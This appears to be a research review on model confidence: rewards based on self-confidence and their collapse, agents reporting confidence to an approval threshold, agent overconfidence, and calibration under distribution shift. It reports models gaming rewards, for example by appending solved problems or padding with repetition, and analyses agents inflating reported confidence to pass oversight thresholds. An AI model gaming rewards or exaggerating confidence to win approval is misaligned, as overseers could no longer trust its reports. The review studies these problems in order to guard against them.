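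## What happens when a model is rewarded for being confident?

A reward for calibrated confidence compares confidence with correctness, so it needs reference answers, which many tasks lack. Someone must write and check one for every training question, and this gets harder as models approach expert ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to train without them. One is to reward the model for confidence itself, on the assumption that confident answers are more often right. This assumption is often good enough at the start of training, but the reward has no term for correctness. Training therefore directly optimises confidence as a proxy for correctness, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

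### Three rewards that need no answers

Two of these rewards use the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. The entropy reward favours responses whose token probabilities are concentrated:

reward = −(1/T) Σ H_t, where H_t = −Σ p_t(v) ln p_t(v).

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

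Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from treating all V tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely:

self-certainty = −(1/(T × V)) Σ ln(V × p_t(v)),

with the sum over every position and every token. The table compares the two measures at one position, for an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 1.39 | 0 |
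| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

Entropy cannot fall below zero, but self-certainty keeps growing as unlikely tokens become less likely. Yang and colleagues warn against treating low entropy as a probability of being correct unless something else links it to correctness.

The majority-vote reward ignores token probabilities. The model answers the same question N times, and

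reward = 1 if the answer is the most common of the N, and 0 otherwise.

If seven of ten attempts give 12 and three give 15, each of the seven earns 1, even if the answer is 15.

### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where the majority-vote reward leads. Reinforcement learning often maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. The best solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by e^(1/β) and rescales the total to 1. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

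p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

If p = 0.6 and 1/β = 1, each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e. The first round gives p′ = 0.6e/(0.6e + 0.4) ≈ 0.80, the second gives 0.92 and the third gives 0.97.

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. If one of two answers starts with a probability of 0.6, the probability of the other falls from 0.4 to 0.20 and then 0.08, whether that other answer is wrong or right.

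The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. Under these assumptions, that probability converges to 1, and the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step. The final model gives only responses that end in its original majority answer. He et al. extend the analysis to entropy, self-certainty and similar rewards.

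The stated rate is an upper limit on the speed of this change, because real training takes one gradient step per round and covers only part of the distance. The two assumptions also don't quite establish the conclusion, since a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The direction of change is better supported than its speed or end point.

The theorem accounts for both a gain in accuracy and a loss of calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On every question it gives one answer 60% of the time, and this more common answer is right on 60 of the questions. If its confidence is measured by how often it gives the more common answer, it is perfectly calibrated. A single attempt is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. After complete sharpening, the model always gives the more common answer, so accuracy rises from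 52% to 60%, but confidence rises from 60% to 100% and ECE rises from 0 to 0.40.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that taking more samples makes the result of a majority vote more consistent but cannot correct it when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins the vote about 65% of the time with three samples and 98% of the time with 101.

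### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model with no instruction-tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from true answers and another from majority votes. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote copy at first matched or beat the copy trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell, along with the share of its rewards that agreed with the true answers, while its reward kept rising.

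To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of samples per question across five confidence rewards. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most helpful settings combined, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Their own runs do not support their claim that the collapse is inevitable. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already trained on worked reasoning, was trained with majority-vote rewards, those rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model collapsed on programming tasks with entropy, self-certainty and two related rewards. Whether the model collapsed therefore depended on the reward or the task.

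The collapse took three forms in He and colleagues' experiments:

- **Gradual decline.** Models trained on self-certainty or majority votes got worse slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is a product of token probabilities. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003, so the model learned to write less.
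- **Repetition.** Rewards that average entropy or log-probability over the tokens do not favour short responses in this way. Repeated text is easy to predict, however, so the model could raise its average by padding its answers with it.

It is hard to predict from the reward formula alone how a model's responses will change. All four of Jin and colleagues' rewards averaged over tokens, yet responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. Responses from a model that learned from real program tests stayed at about 5,300 tokens. Repetition also increased under the four rewards but remained rare.

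### One problem at a time

He and colleagues also tested whether the reward corrected mistakes or only strengthened existing preferences. They chose 25 mathematics problems at random and trained the model on each one separately for 100 rounds, rewarding the log-probability of the response. In 22 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

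The researchers chose six problems on which the reward mostly favoured wrong responses, and trained the model on each in turn. A less expected result was that its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The theorem treats each problem separately, so it does not explain this.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each update to a model's weights combines the effects of hundreds of problems. Wrong votes tend to be wrong in unrelated ways, so their effects largely cancel, while the effects of correct votes add up. On five models, majority votes and true answers changed the weights in the same average direction, within measurement error. Reversing 20% of the true labels at random left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine between the two directions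 (1 if they are identical) to 0.29.

This explains why early training on imperfect votes can work, but training on true answers still works better. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem and scored the most common one. Accuracy had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on majority votes and to 84.5% with training on true answers. The errors in successive updates had also begun to add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

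*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows how shared weights could eventually produce the collapse. In a training set of N problems, a preference specific to one problem gets only 1/N of the training signal, while a bias that affects every problem, such as one toward a particular answer, gets all of it. When there are few problems, the model becomes certain of a separate answer to each before such a bias can grow, but when there are many, the bias has time to take over and the model may end up giving the same answer to everything. In Ding's mathematical model, doubling the strength of the shared influence cuts the number of problems needed for collapse to about a quarter.

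Ding tested the idea on a very small network that had to say which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. Some versions collapsed to one answer for every input. Removing the shared bias prevented the collapse, and putting the bias back made it return. Forecasts made from the network before it was trained on votes were much less successful, matching the outcome in 71% of cases and usually underestimating the risk. The experiment supports the mechanism, but developers cannot use it to determine how much data a large language model can safely use.

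### Self-certainty as a weight

Some of the best early results came from rewarding self-certainty. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model trained on true answers. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model trained on true answers scored 8.5%.

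Some of the gains from this kind of training have little to do with better judgement. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on school arithmetic problems rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, largely because it stopped answering chat-style prompts with gibberish.

The results depended heavily on how Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty in training. When they maximised it directly, by adjusting the weights to make the token probabilities more concentrated, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Their main method instead used self-certainty as the reward in GRPO, which weights each response by how its reward compares with the rest of its group. The model wrote seven responses to each problem, and training shifted probability from the less certain ones to the more certain ones. This method used self-certainty only to rank responses the model had already written, and training stayed stable. The trained model's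 self-certainty also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than that of the model trained on true answers, so discrimination can improve even as overall confidence rises.

Training was also stable only when the scorer changed along with the model. When the original model supplied the self-certainty scores throughout, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by appending an extra problem that it had already solved, and its accuracy on the real problems collapsed.

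Later, longer experiments suggest that weighting delays the collapse without preventing it. At Zhao and colleagues' usual batch size, two passes through their data take fewer than 120 updates. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models could learn mathematics and science from rewards based on their own outputs, but they cite earlier work in which prolonged training on such rewards led to collapse. Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original self-certainty paper, saw accuracy on programming problems fall to 9.3% by step 200. Trained with real program tests instead, the same model reached 15.4% by step 100.

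### Where such rewards remain useful

He et al. found that small training sets avoided the collapse. They ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on subsets of DAPO-17k. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but reward and accuracy again diverged in runs with 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems where the initial majority answer was almost always wrong improved results on other competition problems.

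Rewarding confidence suits test-time training, in which a model practises on the questions it has to answer. On a set of 40 competition problems, the reward and the accuracy both rose and then levelled off. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports average gains of 20.4 percentage points from majority-vote training and 21.7 from a graded measure of agreement, across 42 combinations of model and test.

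These are gains in accuracy, but they make agreement among the model's answers a poor warning sign of error afterwards. If someone samples the trained model ten times and gets ten identical answers, the agreement may only reflect the reward. Overall reward accuracy can also mislead. *TRUER* (2026) found that, late in one run, 82% of the remaining reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, yet overall reward accuracy stayed high because wrong answers outside the winning group correctly earned nothing.

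Developers can also train a model briefly with a confidence reward to estimate how much it would gain from ordinary training on true answers, then discard the trained model. He et al. recorded how many steps seven models lasted before fewer than 1% of rewards were accurate. Models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

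Confidence rewards have had mixed results as a warm-up for training with true answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained for one pass with self-certainty and then one with true answers scored 67.2% on the mathematics test, compared with 64.4% after two passes with true answers. Jin and colleagues found no significant benefit on programming.

### Why external checks behave differently

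An external check changes which answer the update makes more likely. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6. Majority voting will usually drive the right answer's probability towards zero. If a program tests the answers and rewards only the right one, the same formula with 1/β = 1 raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.64 and then 0.83. The model must sometimes produce the right answer for this to work, but that answer need not be its most likely one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to voting, using an external tool to overturn popular but false answers.

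A study by He and colleagues tested a less independent check on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions, and those judgements supplied the reward. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned version succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so the method depended on how well the model could follow instructions to check its work.

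Countdown is a favourable case because few real tasks are so easy to check. Program tests can miss faults, and a model may learn to exploit those gaps. Even a perfect check of correctness can leave the model overconfident, because it rewards only right answers.

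## Is reported confidence reliable when permission to act depends on it?

Some software lets an AI agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) act without human approval only if it reports enough confidence. A coding agent that reports 92% might merge its own change, while one that reports 60% has to wait for a person to approve it. If the agent's reward also depends on acting, reporting higher confidence can raise that reward even if the report is inaccurate. A proper scoring rule makes an honest report earn the highest expected reward only if the report doesn't affect the agent's reward in any other way.

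### How far the report rises

Suppose that an action has probability p of succeeding and the agent reports r. The agent loses a Brier penalty with weight w_C and gains w_A from acting. In the simplest case the chance of approval equals the report. Leaving out a term that does not depend on r, the expected reward is

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A·r.

The derivative is −2w_C(r − p) + w_A, which is zero at

r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

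With w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.2, the agent adds 0.1 to every report, up to the maximum of 1. Anyone who knew the weights could subtract most of this inflation.

A threshold causes more trouble. Suppose the rule approves any action reported at 0.8 or above, and the true probability is 0.6. Reporting 0.8 adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the Brier penalty, so the agent gains by exaggerating whenever w_A is more than 0.04·w_C. A report of 0.7 would lose reward without getting the action approved, so the agent reports either 0.6 or exactly 0.8. Because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, small exaggerations lose very little reward. If the true probability is 0.75, reporting 0.8 is worthwhile whenever w_A is more than 0.0025·w_C.

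If w_A = 0.04·w_C, every action with a true probability between 0.6 and 0.8 is reported at 0.8, so no later adjustment of the reports can separate these actions.

### The trilemma

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) studies three goals for an agent whose permission to act depends on its reported confidence. Helpfulness means always choosing the most valuable action, calibration means reporting each action's true probability of success, and autonomy means getting approval every time. If the best action has a 60% chance of success and the approval threshold is 80%, the agent cannot achieve all three. It can ask a person, exaggerate its confidence, or choose a less useful action that is at least 80% likely to succeed.

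This conflict follows almost directly from the definitions. It is not a fault in the rule, because an overseer who sets the threshold at 0.8 wants to stop actions for which p is 0.6. The more informative results concern when an agent will exaggerate and what the overseer can do about it. They all assume that the agent knows p and the overseer does not, but their other assumptions differ.

| Result | Main assumptions |
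|---|---|
| The three goals conflict | A strictly proper scoring rule, and some tasks whose best action falls below the threshold |
| Any two goals are compatible | A sharp threshold; for calibration with autonomy, also a safe enough action for every task |
| The inflation formula | An approval rule that varies smoothly with the report, and a small reward for acting |
| A sharp threshold is the overseer's best rule | The Brier score, an equal and limited reward for acting on every task, and an agent that keeps to the best action |
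| Gradient training pushes honest reports upwards | The Brier score, and random variation in reports that is symmetric, single-peaked and unlimited in range |

The fourth result lets the overseer compensate for exaggeration. If the overseer wants to approve actions with a probability of at least 0.6 and knows that w_A = 0.04·w_C, a threshold of 0.8 admits exactly those actions, although many of the reports are false. To admit only actions with a probability of at least 0.8, the overseer would have to require a report of 1. If w_A were any larger relative to w_C, some actions below 0.8 would also get a report of 1, and no threshold would exclude them.

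The result of training depends on how the agent explores. With a sharp threshold, raising a report from 0.6 to 0.65 only loses reward if 0.65 is still below the threshold, so a learner that tries small changes may remain honest. Larger random variation sometimes pushes a report over the threshold, and the extra reward then reinforces the higher report. Lovén and colleagues also construct cases with skewed variation in which training leaves honest reports unchanged or lowers them.

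The conflict can disappear under the weaker kind of calibration that ECE measures, because an agent can satisfy it by always reporting the same confidence. For example, half of an agent's best actions might have a probability of 0.95 and half 0.7, with an approval threshold between 0.7 and 0.825. If the agent always reports the average, 0.825, it gets approval for all of them, including those at 0.7. A low ECE therefore does not show that a threshold is stopping the actions it should.

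### How many cases reveal inflation

An overseer can detect inflated confidence by comparing reports with outcomes, but Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the inflation. By their bound, about 150 cases are enough to detect inflation of 0.2, and about 2,400 are enough for 0.05, with at most a 5% chance of either a false alarm or a miss. If an overseer groups reports together and only a quarter of them are inflated by 0.2, the average inflation is 0.05, so the larger number applies.

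Claims of certainty are easier to check, because one failure disproves them. If an agent always reports a confidence of 1 but succeeds 80% of the time, the probability of seeing at least one failure in 14 cases is more than 95%.

### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, using 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They sampled up to 32 answers to each task and took the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence. A program then selected the answer with the highest reward. The reward combined a Brier term, which depended on whether the answer was right, with a bonus for reaching the confidence threshold. Six sample sizes, six bonuses, three thresholds and five random seeds made 540 configurations. In the table, Cohen's d is a difference measured in standard deviations.

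| Comparison | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 32 answers against one, no bonus | Brier score fell by 0.277 (50%) | 1.31 |
| Largest bonus against none, 32 answers | Brier score rose by 0.113 (41%) | 1.10 |
| Tasks below the threshold against the rest, with a bonus | Much more inflation below the threshold | 5.35 |

As predicted, inflation also tended to rise with the bonus, and selected confidences clustered just above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, 18.6% of below-threshold tasks had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 for single answers, compared with 65.8% under selection.

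The largest effect is the least informative because it also appeared, with a d of 6.47, when the program picked answers at random, so it reflects the model's existing overconfidence on hard tasks. The other four effects disappeared under random selection. All five predictions held again on two more open models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b, where the harm from the bonus had a d of 0.76 and 1.06 respectively. The researchers had revised two of the five tests after first specifying them, and archived both versions.

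The selection program used the reward only to choose among the model's answers, and the model's weights did not change. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so when the bonus was two or four times the weight on that penalty, the program always ranked answers that reached the threshold above those that did not. The experiment shows that a model's ordinary answers vary enough for such selection to damage calibration. Lovén and colleagues leave to future work whether a model trained on this reward would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

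It also does not test stated confidence. The researchers abandoned an earlier version that used it, because stated confidence was 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

### Forecasts that drive decisions

A related problem had already come up in research on prediction markets. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm showed that if a deterministic rule turns an expert's forecasts into a decision, no scoring rule can make honest reporting strictly best for the expert. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which looks more likely to make a profit.

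A company is choosing between investments in solar and wind, and its current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements to the forecast of the option it chooses, since only that option produces an outcome to score. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes the worse investment, even though the expert had no preference between the two.

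An agent that gains from acting does have a preference about the decision. The nearest precedent is Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which considers an expert who cares what the decision maker does. His remedy, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is to compensate the expert for any loss the decision causes. A developer could similarly give an agent the same reward whether or not the rule permits its action. This would restore honest reporting, but the agent would no longer gain by choosing actions that deserve permission.

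### Randomising the decision

Chen and colleagues prove that a market for such forecasts can make honesty strictly best only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts say. The market then divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the company takes the favourite 90% of the time and the alternative 10%, a score on the alternative is multiplied by ten. On average, each forecast contributes its full score, so an expert gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam, picks it at random, and gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked.

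This method requires the company to sometimes make the investment it expects to be worse. It can do so very rarely, but if it does so only once in a thousand times, the score on that occasion must count a thousand times over, which makes payments erratic. Randomly approving doubtful actions may also be unacceptable for an agent whose mistakes could do serious harm.

Randomisation also does not remove an agent's own interest in acting. Suppose the rule approves 90% of actions reported above the threshold and 10% of those below it. Inflating a report past the threshold still raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points. With a true probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8, inflation benefits the agent when w_A exceeds 0.05·w_C, compared with 0.04·w_C without randomisation. Removing the incentive entirely would require making approval independent of the report, so the report could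 no longer help decide which actions to allow.

Other schemes avoid randomisation by eliciting less information. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its outcome. According to Lovén and colleagues' summary, the expected value of the recommended action is all that such an expert can be made to report honestly. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast an observable proxy for each action's consequences, so that their scores no longer depend on which action is chosen. This helps only to the extent that the proxy tracks the consequences.

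### Separating the forecaster from the actor

A developer can instead have a separate critic report confidence. The actor proposes an action, and the critic, trained only on the Brier score, estimates its chance of success. Because the critic's reward doesn't depend on whether the action is approved, it gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. CoCA does something similar within one model by rewarding answer and confidence tokens separately. This would offer the same protection if no reward for acting reached the confidence tokens.

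Lovén and colleagues assume in their proof that the critic has as much information about the action's chances as the actor does. They point out that small errors in the critic's estimates affect approvals more than calibration. Suppose that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors add only 0.0025 to the Brier score, but they move the estimates for about 2% of all actions from below the threshold to above it.

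Their other remedy is to specify in advance which tasks the agent must hand over. This requires a competent person or system to receive those tasks. It also requires a way to enforce the rule, because the agent still has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

### How well agents predict their own success

Removing the incentive to exaggerate helps only if the forecaster can tell which actions will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this ability on 100 difficult software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each repair, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the repair would succeed. The second agent could read files but not run code. It made separate estimates before the attempt, after reading the finished repair, and after reading it with instructions to look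 for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the attempt | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after bug-hunting | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
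| AUROC after bug-hunting | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

A rule that accepted any repair rated at 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the failed repairs if the ratings were made after ordinary review, and 45% if they were made after bug-hunting. The AUROC figures are too imprecise to rank the methods, but all are low. Forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures at least as well as those made after ordinary review, possibly because a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer.

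For GPT-5.2-Codex, bug-hunting lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs. Ordinary recalibration gave a much lower ECE of 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the recalibrated confidence scores must lie fairly close to the 35% success rate, so almost no repairs would pass a threshold of 0.8.

More recent models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. The gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points on a harder benchmark, because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates did.

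Seeing more of an attempt does not reliably improve a model's estimate of whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the second agent usually lost confidence while reading an unfinished attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed.

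Confidence estimates made at each step of a task also need care. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that each estimate should predict whether the whole task will succeed, since many different next steps may be acceptable. It warns that a score pooled over all steps and tasks reflects differences in difficulty and progress as well as real foresight. An agent could score well just by being more confident on easier tasks.

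### Incentives or poor self-knowledge?

These experiments did not reward the models for high estimates, and in one of them overconfidence lost money. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, even after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and earned more.

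The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated estimates. If a model had a more accurate estimate than the one it reported, it would have declined the contracts it expected to fail. This suggests that the models judged their own abilities poorly rather than misreporting their confidence, but the evidence is not conclusive. Sonnet 3.5 reduced the number of contracts it accepted much more than it reduced its stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but the same pattern would appear if the model acted on lower confidence than it reported.

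Kaddour and colleagues also checked on 25 tasks whether models favour their own work. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of repairs, so self-preference does not explain the general result.

Models may also hold information about whether they will succeed that their reported confidence leaves out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted agents' success more accurately from their internal activations than from their outputs, across three small models and three kinds of programming task. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, improved calibration and discrimination by fitting a simple separate model to features of an agent's whole run. Models' knowledge of what they can answer may also generalise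 poorly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to predict which questions they could answer, and the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

Incentives may still have shaped the models during training, since human raters mark down hedged answers and right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses. Lovén and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of models trained with RLHF to rewards that lack a calibration term, not to their trilemma. The measurements so far are therefore not evidence that agents exaggerate their confidence to win approval to act.

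A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with an approval threshold of 0.7 and the other with 0.9, and compare the confidence they report on the same tasks. If each copy's reports clustered just above its own threshold, poor self-knowledge alone would not explain the pattern.

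## Does calibration measured on a test set hold in real use?

A calibration figure applies to a model on a particular population. If the cases change, the same model's confidence can stop matching its accuracy without any visible sign in its output. Suppose a network reads scans at a hospital where 20% of patients have a certain disease. It flags 80% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones, and gives a probability of disease of 0.80 to everyone it flags and 0.05 to everyone else. The table compares 1,000 patients at this hospital with 1,000 at a screening clinic where only 2% are ill. Ill patients' scans look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients' scans.

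| | Hospital | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who are ill | 160 of 200 (80%) | 16 of 65 (25%) |
| Other patients who are ill | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4 of 935 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy | 92% | 94.7% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.079 |

The change in base rate alone makes the model miscalibrated. It gives a flagged patient at the clinic an 80% probability of disease when the true probability is 25%. Accuracy rises because more of the clinic's patients are healthy, and healthy people are easier to classify. AUROC stays the same, so staff who tracked only those two measures would not notice the problem.

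If only the base rate has changed, a simple correction works. It multiplies the odds of disease by the new ratio of ill to healthy patients and divides them by the old ratio. Here the factor is (0.02/0.98)/(0.20/0.80) = 0.082, which turns odds of 4 into 0.33, or a probability of 25%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same correction in logarithms and cites work in which 50 labelled examples from the new population recovered most of the lost calibration. Fifty may be too few for a rare disease, though, because more than a third of random samples of 50 patients at the clinic would contain nobody who was ill.

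It is also hard to know whether the base rate has changed or something else has. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe to judge whether a video model had seen enough of a clip to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was 14% accurate with the old decision threshold and 87% accurate with a threshold chosen for the new data. These accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the probe gave nearly every clip one answer at the old threshold and the opposite answer at the new one. The improvement may therefore owe little to the probe's ability to tell sufficient clips from insufficient ones. The paper also found that changing the threshold helped only when the base rate had changed, and otherwise made accuracy slightly worse.

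Houben and colleagues note that shifts also come from weather, camera set-ups and imaging protocols. For language models, users are a source of shift too. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) examined 192 real changes in prompts over time, between user groups and between regions, and found that models followed instructions less well after these changes. They measured performance, not calibration, but their results suggest that shift is a normal part of use.

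### Image classifiers under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early test. It distorts the photographs in two datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. It also tests a model that predicts clicks on adverts, after replacing some of its input categories at random. The table gives the ECE across the altered versions of each dataset.

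| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

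Temperature scaling helped on photographs, but much less as the distortion grew, and it made the advert model worse. Ensembles held up best on photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' benefit did not come from size alone. In a test that mixed familiar bacteria with unfamiliar ones, fewer than 65% of even the best method's predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were right.

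Some newer networks become better calibrated under shift. Hekler and colleagues, who had found recent image models underconfident on ImageNet, also tested them on a newly collected version of the dataset. The recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it cancelled part of the recent models' underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removed this benefit. Under the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised the ECE of one recent model, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034.

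The advantage disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on medical images of skin, and ECE again rose with the error rate for every design. They conclude that the models were robust on ImageNet because their training had included vast numbers of similar photographs, not because of the networks' design.

The most severe recent results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on top of 16 fixed image networks and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and ECE was about 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the networks. Low accuracy is expected when cloud hides the scene, but confidence should have fallen too, and it stayed high.

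Testing networks on clear images also gave little help in choosing one for cloudy images. Lehmann and colleagues compared the networks' rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Between clear and moderately cloudy images, the correlation was 0.39 for accuracy rankings and only 0.07 for ECE rankings. These figures are imprecise because they come from 16 networks, but the correlations also fell as noise and blur increased. They also checked 152 papers on models for satellite data and found none that reported a calibration metric.

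Abstention also failed on cloudy images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain fell to zero as cloud increased, and for the most overconfident networks, discarding them lowered accuracy.

### Which methods degrade least

For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including new scanners, different patient populations and cameras in new locations. Starting from a large pretrained model instead of random weights improved calibration regardless of the recalibration method, as did averaging several networks. Doing both gave the best calibration overall. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked better under shift than applying it to the average.

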